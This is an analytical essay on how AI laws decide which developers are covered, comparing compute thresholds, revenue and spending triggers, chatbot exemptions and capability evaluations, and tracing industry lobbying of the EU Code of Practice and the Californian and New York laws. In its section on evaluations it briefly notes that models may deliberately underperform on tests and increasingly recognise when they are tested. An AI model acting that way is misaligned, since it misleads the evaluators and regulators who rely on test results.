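In vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and quantity of computation or on a model's actual risks. Critics of compute thresholds have a good deal of evidence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have been giving language models the equivalent of a doubling of training compute about every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. If that rate held after October 2023, a developer in October 2026 could match a hypothetical 10^26 FLOP model from 2023 with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount the 70-billion-parameter model used. Neither the EU threshold nor any of the American ones would cover the new model.

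That is a reason to lower the threshold, whereas the rising count of models is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler list further reasons on both sides. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it, and an increase in the number of people trying to misuse AI could be a reason to lower it. A company trying to shape the threshold can therefore find a respectable technical argument for whichever direction it prefers.

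Defenders reply that compute is meant to be an initial filter, not a measure of risk. In Heim and Koessler's account, it identifies the models that deserve a closer look, and other tests determine what a developer must do about them. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it easily before training starts. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

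*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the newsletter Transformer, argues that without a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every model, which only the largest companies could easily afford. A threshold that rises slowly limits the testing to a handful of rich developers. On this view, an incumbent that wanted to burden its challengers should campaign against compute thresholds, and anyone who proposes replacing them should have to explain what small companies would do instead.

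The filter argument is convincing for Executive Order 14110, where crossing the threshold meant little more than reporting to the government. It fits the EU less well, where crossing the threshold brings duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft, unless the developer's rebuttal succeeds. Heim and Koessler consider even this mostly consistent with a filter. But heavier duties give companies a stronger reason to stay below the threshold and make it harder to excuse a crude measure as a first step.

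### Who controls the number and the count

Legislators set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations in the AI Act and 10^26 in the state laws. A company that wants a different number has to ask for it, and the request will probably become public, as Microsoft's letter did.

Control over the counting rules is spread more widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The Commission fills the gap with guidelines that it can revise without a vote in Parliament. Heim and Koessler suggest following the method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The method may be sound, but a government that adopted it would be letting four incumbents define how their own compute is measured. In its June 2025 paper, Microsoft urged the EU's AI Office to support and use international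 efforts to standardise the calculation, which could have a similar result.

Developers measure their own training compute. Outsiders can check that figure better than most claims about AI, because a large training run leaves traces at the company that supplied the computing power. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute. But the supplier would not always be independent, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out much of the world's computing power and also develop AI models.

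Firms can shape a compute threshold most easily through its exemptions. The ones that matter exclude from the count any compute used for training parent models, generating published synthetic data, answering queries, or making modifications that take less than a third of the original model's training compute. Each exclusion has a reasonable technical justification, and few people outside the industry could say how many models it exempts. The Act's exemption for open-source models is less useful to a leading developer because it does not cover models with systemic risk. Some American laws add a revenue test, which exempts companies instead of models.

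The Commission can change the EU threshold by itself through a delegated act, while the American states need new legislation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary. Each year that the threshold stays at 10^25, the heavier duties reach more companies, including some that nobody would have called leading developers in 2023. More companies then have a reason to ask for a higher threshold, and the Commission has a stronger case for granting it.

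## What happens when revenue, cost or product type decides who is covered?

A compute threshold alone applies equally to a start-up and a company with $40 billion in revenue if they train the same model. American state legislators have tried to distinguish between them by adding a monetary threshold to the definition, based at first on the cost of the training run and more recently on the developer's annual revenue.

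| Version | Models covered | Companies with the full duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or likely to perform as well as such a model did in 2024 | Any developer of one |
| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute | Any developer of one |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Those that have spent over $100 million in total training frontier models |
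| SB 53, the RAISE Act since March 2026, and Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |

### From training cost to revenue in California

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models that used less compute but could "reasonably be expected" to match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. This clause would have kept the bill from going out of date as algorithms improved. The State Assembly replaced it with a cost floor, so that in the final text a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

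As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the performance clause was an alternative to the compute threshold and so widened the bill, whereas the cost floor was an additional condition and narrowed it. The floor made no difference in 2024, when any training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million anyway. But computing gets cheaper. Under the final text, the compute a model needed to be covered was in effect

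the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million ÷ price per FLOP).

If the price of compute fell to $25 million per 10^26 FLOP, the $100 million threshold would rise to the equivalent of 4 × 10^26 FLOP without a vote. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million.

The amendments followed complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the cost floor was a response to perhaps the most common criticism of the trigger, that falling prices would make it cover far more than frontier models. Neither account attributes the $100 million figure to a particular company. The leading developers had little to gain from it because they were going to spend more than that on their next models anyway, so a company some way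 behind them had more reason to want it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections support covering more models or regulating uses, whereas the bill's opponents had argued that it would stifle innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply even more narrowly to large companies. But SB 53 requires much less of them, so the size test was probably not his main objection to the earlier bill.

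Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has a few light duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments.

It is hard to establish who asked for the revenue test. The San Francisco Public Press (2026), a local news outlet, sent a public-records request to Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, for documents about his contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release the documents. California's open-records law for the legislature shields lawmakers' correspondence. The same investigation reports that tech lobbyists told Wiener they disapproved of early versions of the bill, and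 that late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and dropped outside audits. These amendments changed the duties rather than the definition of who has them.

Lobbying registers help only a little here. The Markup's *Google wasn’t against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had publicly stated a position on only one. Tracing a firm's influence starts with a search for dated written requests, which would miss most of whatever Google wanted from the other 16 bills.

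### How New York came to copy California

When New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025, it defined a "large developer" by cost, as one that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), moved the $5 million figure into a clause about distilled models.

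A New York governor may take until the end of the year to act on a bill, and may agree to sign it on condition that legislators pass "chapter amendments" afterwards. In December 2025, Governor Hochul used this power to propose replacing the whole RAISE Act with California's SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which cites two people who had read the draft. The sponsors saved some provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not their definitions. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes the new definition of a frontier model as lifted almost verbatim from California. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

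In this case, there is a record of what an industry group asked for and when. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that Julie Samuels, president of the industry association Tech:NYC, said while the bill was on Hochul's desk that the governor and the sponsors had "an opportunity to streamline our framework" with California's. She wanted the two states to create a national standard. The outcome closely matches her request.

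Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an attack ad against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill who was running for Congress. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, as had the bill's supporters. Sources told Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to raise money from both sides. Her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions.

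Lobbying may not fully explain Hochul's draft. Lapowsky's sources said that it went further than Tech:NYC had been pushing for, and that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul also had other reasons to match California's law, which another Democratic governor had just signed, at a time when President Trump was threatening to override state AI laws for being a patchwork. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that her office insisted on California's approach and that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists).

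Industry therefore quite likely influenced the decision to import California's text. It is much less certain that industry influenced the revenue test in particular, because the test arrived as part of a package and nobody is on record asking for it. Gounardes's remark is consistent with who gained. Google and Meta are covered under either definition, but an investor in a laboratory that has raised billions and sells almost nothing would much prefer a test based on revenue.

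No one could have inferred any of this from the letters sent to legislators. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters supported the original bill, including some from start-ups and venture capital firms. The negotiations over chapter amendments, which decided the matter, are not public.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Maldonado says matches California's definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws.

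### The distillation clause

The removal of distilled models from the RAISE Act drew the angriest reaction. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. The sponsors had meant the clause on distilled models to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on the outputs of larger ones.

The June 2025 text does not fully support this. It treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million, but nearly all of the duties fell on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that had distilled one model for $6 million would have had none of those duties. It would have needed 17 such models to pass the $100 million threshold.

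Only companies already above $100 million were certain to be affected by the clause. The leading American developers sell small, cheap versions of their best models. Under the clause, any such version made by distillation for more than $5 million would have needed the same testing and safeguards as the original. Since March 2026, it needs them only if it exceeds 10^26 FLOP by itself. Deleting the clause therefore helped the incumbents at least as much as the Chinese challenger that critics said it favored. This does not show that an incumbent asked for the deletion, because the clause had no counterpart in the Californian text.

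### What a revenue floor does

A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies most, but a revenue floor limits that effect. If publishing and maintaining a safety framework costs $2 million a year, a company above the $500 million floor pays at most 0.4% of its revenue. Companies below the floor do not have to publish a framework, so a law of this kind is a weak barrier to entry.

The revenue floor is also hard for a very large company to escape. Auditors check reported revenue, investors and tax authorities read it, and most companies want it to look as high as possible. The test uses gross revenue, so a developer cannot reduce the figure by spending more. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines affiliates to include any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.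 To get under the floor by breaking itself up, a company with $40 billion in revenue would need to split into at least 80 pieces, with nobody in control of any two of them.

The floor works less well in four situations.

- A laboratory can raise billions of dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world and have next to no revenue. It has only the light duties until it starts selling.
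- Revenue counts from the preceding calendar year. A company that goes from $300 million to $2 billion in a year remains "small" until the following January, which is a long time in this industry.
- An incumbent may own a large share of a laboratory without controlling it. The New York statute does not define control, so a 45% stake with a few special rights would give lawyers something to argue about.
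- A rich company can buy a model from a poor one. The June 2025 text handled this case expressly: whoever acquired full rights to a frontier model became its large developer. The amended definition has no such clause, and a frontier developer is now someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model. If the buyer goes on to fine-tune it, the buyer may be covered, depending on whether the original training run counts as its own.

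Three hypothetical firms show how much coverage depends on the choice of test. The example assumes that cloud prices have fallen to $75 million per 10^26 FLOP. Alder is an incumbent. Birch is a laboratory with a famous founder, a lot of investor money and one small product. Cedar is a start-up that trains carefully on a modest budget.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $20 million | $60 million |
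| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost of that run | $375 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, final text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Full duties | Light duties | Light duties |

Alder's position never changes, which is the best evidence that size tests resist being shaped by the largest firms. It gains only on its small models. If it spends $30 million distilling one with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the June 2025 text covers that model but the later laws do not.

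Birch gains most from the move to revenue, although its model is more powerful than Cedar's and it can easily afford a safety team. Cedar loses a little, because a cost floor would have exempted it entirely. Under the amended New York law, Cedar has to publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so neither Birch nor Cedar would face a fine under it for ignoring these duties.

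This result will seem odd to anyone who thinks the danger comes from capable models, and Lapowsky reports it as one of the main differences between the two texts. One defence is that revenue roughly tracks how many people use a model, so a company with $20 million in sales does not have many users. This defence fails for risks that arise inside the laboratory, such as theft of the weights, and it fails if Birch gives its model away.

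A cost floor catches Birch but gives a developer more room to dispute the result. Using average cloud prices was sensible because it stops a company that makes its own chips from reporting a low internal cost. But the New York text counted only "the final training run", which leaves out failed runs and experiments, and it left the assessment to whoever trained the model. Alder's cost of $375 million is too high to dispute, but a company whose run cost $105 million might well reasonably assess it at $98 million.

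### Regulating the company by what it spends

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI law apply to large developers as businesses, rather than basing coverage on their models. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published their paper in July 2025. Ball joined the White House science office soon after writing it, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that a law could count spending on compute instead.

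They argue in part that a model is a poor unit to regulate. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A developer might also run hundreds of such models together, or use a covered model to invent a more efficient design and then train the next model with compute below the threshold. Some dangers have little to do with any model's properties. A company may let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these, and it makes the distillation clause unnecessary because covering Alder also covers its small models.

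Ball and Ramakrishnan also think AI developers resemble banks. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change constantly and a failure in the firm can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines product by product, since a drug takes years to develop and does not change after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks seems right for companies that update their models every few weeks on their own servers. It fits less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer's internal procedures no longer affect that copy.

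The first objection they consider is that companies would divide their spending among several legal entities. They answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in bankruptcy, labour, banking and other areas of law, and that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt would be conspicuous. This is persuasive about the largest firms. But companies are more likely to evade the threshold by classifying spending so that it doesn't count. Unlike revenue, "covered artificial intelligence research and development" is not a standard line in a company's accounts. The sample definition depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, so Alder would have to decide how much of its spending on chips, data centres and product engineering counts. Alder spends $10 billion a year and could not plausibly get below $1 billion this way, but a company spending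 $1.3 billion might.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned by a different objection, that a law limited to the biggest spenders will miss dangerous capabilities if they spread to many cheaper models. They concede this and admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They maintain that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks and need rules of their own.

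Lobbying could also affect where the spending threshold is set. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect an entity trigger to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The leading companies may change slowly, but spending has risen quickly, and a billion dollars will not always single out a handful of firms. Still, a legislator can understand a dispute about a billion dollars more easily than one about whether synthetic training data counts towards 10^26 FLOP, which makes it harder to change the threshold quietly.

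A spending trigger gives the most intuitive result for the three invented firms. If Birch spends $1.5 billion a year on research and Cedar $200 million, the trigger covers Alder and Birch but not Cedar. Lawmakers could also combine California's revenue test with the Carnegie trigger, so that a developer is large if it exceeds either figure. This would cover rich laboratories without revenue and add no duties for a company like Cedar.

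### Chatbots housed in other products

Size tests are hard on large companies more or less by definition. A rule based on product type can have the opposite effect, as in the state chatbot bills of 2026.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, all of which resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. Such bills typically require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human, avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts and keep sexual content from minors. But all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service.

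Suppose two companies run the same model. One offers it as a stand-alone app with 200,000 users. The other puts it in a panel beside its search results or in its messaging service, where 300 million people see it. Under the exemption, only the stand-alone app has to comply. Only companies that already own a popular product can benefit from this, because a start-up has no other service to put its chatbot in. Transformer named Google and Meta as companies that might escape. Their separate apps would probably still be covered, as would ChatGPT and Claude.

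Exempting some embedded chatbots is reasonable. A furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries hardly needs a protocol for suicidal users. A bill could exempt chatbots that discuss only the business hosting them. The five bills instead based the exemption on where the chatbot appears, which treats the furniture shop's chatbot the same as a general assistant inside a search engine.

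The bills' rules for children contain another, less visible trigger. In Hawaii, the extra duties began when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. In Arizona, they applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account would not trigger them. A company can thus reduce its obligations by avoiding finding out users' ages. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google and OpenAI, argued that even Hawaii's wording might force companies to verify ages or collect more data about everyone. This is a real drawback, and privacy advocates with no ties to the industry could make the same point.

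How far Google shaped the exemption is uncertain. The company supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii in March 2026. The Chamber of Progress said it had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with legislators. Similar wording in five states makes a common source likely, but proving that the source was Google would require a draft with its name on it. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions.

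*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska among the 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Transformer had expected Nebraska's bill to die in committee. In March, advocates in Colorado were still trying to get the exemptions removed, and one source thought they might succeed.

A company can also try to define the categories before anyone drafts a bill. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes one legal regime for the national-security risks of frontier AI and another for the economic and social effects of widely used AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that this split reserves a new institution for exceptional dangers and leaves most everyday harm to existing law. The criticism is fair, but Google did not invent the division. State legislatures were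 already passing separate laws for frontier AI and chatbots, and Maldonado, who wants a better definition of frontier models, also recommends keeping the two kinds of law apart.

Definitions based on use have a different weakness, which is that they can cover ordinary business activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. They argue that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses, but a medium-sized employer would have had the same problem. Much of the burden of such a law falls on AI companies' customers, and a developer with a large legal department can prepare their paperwork more easily than a new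 competitor can.

### Who controls a size or product test

Legislators write both the financial thresholds and the product definitions, and in the state bills they put the dollar figures in the statute itself. A company that wants to raise a threshold from $500 million to $5 billion must ask for the change openly, or at least persuade someone to introduce a bill with a different number. An exemption for chatbots "within another service" may draw less notice because it contains no number and sounds like a technicality.

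A revenue trigger relies on accounts that the company keeps for other purposes and that outsiders check. A trigger based on training cost or research spending relies largely on the company's own judgement about what to include. A product-type trigger needs no measurement at first, but somebody has to decide, for example, whether an assistant in a search page is a separate service, and the company can design the page to get the answer it wants.

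The exemptions in the size tests mostly benefit outsiders: laboratories with little revenue, start-ups and, in New York, universities doing academic research and a public-private research consortium called Empire AI. Incumbents gain because the tests leave out distilled models, and they may also gain by buying models that others have trained. In the chatbot bills, the exemption directly benefits companies with large existing products.

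Changing a revenue floor later requires a new statute. SB 53 provides for an annual reassessment of its definitions, and from 2028 New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates to the law each year. That office may also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Large frontier developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. They cannot refuse to pay, so this gives them little leverage, but the office's regular contact will be with the few companies that the revenue test covers.

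## Who writes the tests when dangerous capabilities are the trigger?

Compute and revenue are proxies for what legislators fear, such as a model that can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A capability evaluation tests for the ability itself. In principle, it answers Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because it would exempt a huge but harmless model and cover a small, dangerous one. But it also gives developers far more to influence than a FLOP count does, because the company that trained the model usually invents the test.

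Capability tests alone rarely determine whether a law covers a company. In the EU, the compute threshold normally does that, and the test results then determine whether the developer may release the model, must add safeguards first, or must withhold it. Withholding a finished model can cost a company far more than preparing any report.

### From a danger to a verdict

The developer starts by choosing a danger to test for, though companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), also sets out a process by which each company looks for further risks and judges whether they are systemic. The company also writes the scenarios,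 so "cyber offence" might mean a gang emptying bank accounts or a state shutting down a power grid.

Nobody can measure a danger directly, so the developer next turns it into tasks. These may be exam questions, simulated networks for the model to break into, or studies that compare how well people do with and without the model's help. The choice of tasks matters because a model can pass a virology exam and still be little use to someone working in a laboratory. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must use "state-of-the-art" methods. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) tied that phrase to what a majority of AI safety researchers would accept. The final code's glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which gives outsiders a less specific standard to check against.

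The developer has the most discretion in the next step, elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. Testers can give the model more time, better software tools or more attempts, fine-tune it for the task, or use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. If they make little effort, a capable model will look safe. Under the final Code, they must at least match the effort that relevant wrongdoers could make, and must try to keep the model from deliberately underperforming. Newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to how they will behave with users.

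Each signatory also decides what score counts as dangerous, by defining its own "systemic risk tiers" in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model has reached.

Finally, the developer decides from the result whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin, and justifies its decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards or restrict the model, and assess it again before proceeding.

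### The seventh attempt

Suppose a developer builds 40 hacking tasks and decides that a model is dangerous if it solves at least half of them. On a single attempt the model has a 10% chance of solving any given task, and its attempts are independent. If testers allow k attempts and count one success as a pass, the expected score is

1 − 0.9^k.

| Attempts per task | Expected score | Expected score with better tools |
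|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 6 | 47% | 74% |
| 7 | 52% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |

The last column assumes that better tools double the model's chance of success on each attempt. The same model first crosses the 50% line at seven attempts with the basic tools and at four with the better ones.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a server can let software try thousands of times and will usually know at once when it works. Someone growing a virus may need weeks to discover that a step failed, so one or two attempts would be more realistic. A developer can therefore defend a wide range of numbers in good faith, and a reader who sees only "47%" can't tell which one it chose.

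Readers also need results for each task to compare one company's single-attempt score with another's ten-attempt score. A model with a 10% chance at every task scores 10% on one attempt and about 65% with ten. A model with no chance at half of the tasks and a 20% chance at the rest also scores 10% on one attempt, but only about 45% with ten.

Chance also affects the result. With 40 tasks and seven attempts at each, about one in three runs of the whole test would score below 50%, even though the expected score is 52%. A safety margin helps with this. If the developer lowers the line by ten points, the model crosses it with five attempts at each task. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, and the developer proposes its size.

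### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but leaves most of the method to the Code of Practice. In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 outside experts to chair and vice-chair the four working groups writing the code. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the code's second draft, the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including their lack of financial interests.

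The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that about 1,000 stakeholders took part. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns on lobbying, mainly criticises those workshops. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Some 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they could not unmute themselves but submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on one another's. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after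 the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejects this account. Its spokesperson told Euronews that no one had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The statement about channels is hard to reconcile with the announcement of the third draft, in which the Commission offered dedicated workshops to model providers and to member states but said only that the chairs planned further ones for civil society and other industries. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Those participants did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have more access.

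It is reasonable to meet developers separately, because they would have to run the tests and they know which ones are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But the organisers had promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops, and the campaigners' sources say they did not.

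The Commission also hired three organisations to support the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that one, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while it held the contract. It also found that another belonged to Accenture, which sells the large technology companies' products, and that the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had those companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. They did not produce an example of a slanted summary, so this is evidence that the consultants could have influenced the text, not that they did.

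Developers had more leverage from being able to refuse to sign. The Code is voluntary and would have been close to pointless without the leading companies. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative thought the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few American companies that were pressing for a weaker text.

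### What the companies asked for

Four papers in the German federal lobby register show what some of the companies wanted. The register covers attempts to influence the German parliament and government. German officials had a say in the Code because the member states had to approve it through the EU's AI Board.

Google sent its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to the Finance Ministry on 17 February 2025, and its seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* to the Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February. Several unnamed developers had endorsed the position paper and marked it confidential. These dates come from Google Germany's register entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), which lists six papers in all. One of them, at 102 pages, reached the Economy Ministry on the day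 the drafters stopped taking comments on the second draft. The two February papers arrived after that date and before the third draft of 11 March.

The other two papers carry no company name but appear to be Microsoft's. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* dates from February 2025, and its complaint about technical documentation matches the joint paper's almost word for word. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* followed in April.

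All the companies objected to compulsory assessment by outsiders. In its April paper, Microsoft argued that the science of evaluation was young, that few people were qualified to assess these models, and that nobody had well-founded criteria for judging whether an outsider's test was valid. Google warned that outside assessment could create bottlenecks and expose intellectual property. Both said the drafters were going beyond the Act, whose recital 114 lets developers use internal or external testing.

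The legal point is good, but the recital includes the words "as appropriate", and the drafters could reasonably spell out when outside testing is appropriate. The shortage of assessors was also real, but companies will train more only if somebody needs them. The argument that the science is too young is weaker, because if nobody knows how to test a model properly, that is as much a reason to doubt the developer's test as anyone else's.

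### Outside evaluators

The first draft, from November 2024, was fairly strict. It said signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

The second draft was looser. For each systemic risk, a developer needed an outside assessor only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found nobody suitable could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The drafters wrote that this revision responded directly to comments. Developers had called the field immature and feared a hidden system of pre-approval, while other participants wanted stricter rules. An official explanation like this is better evidence of influence than a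 match between two texts, but here the drafters credited both sides.

The developers then went further in the joint paper, asking for outside assessment to be optional, with the Code only encouraging it when both of the draft's conditions held, instead of either one. A company such as Google will seldom lack internal expertise, so this change from "or" to "and" would have excused the largest developers almost every time, while a start-up with a three-person safety team might still have met both conditions. Microsoft's April version added a third condition, that the developer could find qualified assessors.

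The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required outside assessment unless a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed this as making it harder for developers to exempt themselves, though it thought the draft as a whole was considerably weaker than the first. interface (2025), a European think tank, described the issue that month as still "fiercely contested". The final text kept the requirement despite Microsoft's April request, but narrowed it from outside assessments of systemic risk in general to outside model evaluations.

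Under one of the two remaining exemptions, a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without one but must take the extra uncertainty into account. This addresses the complaint about scarce assessors, but it dates from the second draft, so the 2025 papers cannot have prompted it.

The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer model" is more useful to an incumbent. A developer may skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on suitable light-weight benchmarks and no other difference between them suggests materially more risk. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it hasn't gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.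 The developer must know the reference model well, and Samwald and colleagues assume that it does if it built the model. To use another company's model, it needs the parameters and everything else a full assessment would require.

If an incumbent's 2024 flagship solved 41% of a set of hacking tasks and its new budget model solves 38%, the incumbent needs no outside evaluator for cyber offence, provided the other conditions hold. A newcomer whose first model also solves 38% has to find an outside evaluator, because it has no older model of its own for comparison and no access to the incumbent's. The exemption doesn't cover a new flagship that outperforms its predecessors, which is the case that worries people most. It mainly spares established companies the outside evaluation of their smaller models.

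### The list of dangers

Corporate Europe Observatory's best example of a successful request concerns discrimination. In the second draft, "large-scale, illegal discrimination" was one of five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. In their joint paper, the developers asked for it to be removed. In the third draft, it was on a list of risks for potential consideration, and companies had to check a risk on that list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

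The campaigners noticed that Google and Microsoft had made this request in identical words and correctly concluded that the two had coordinated, though only through a joint paper.

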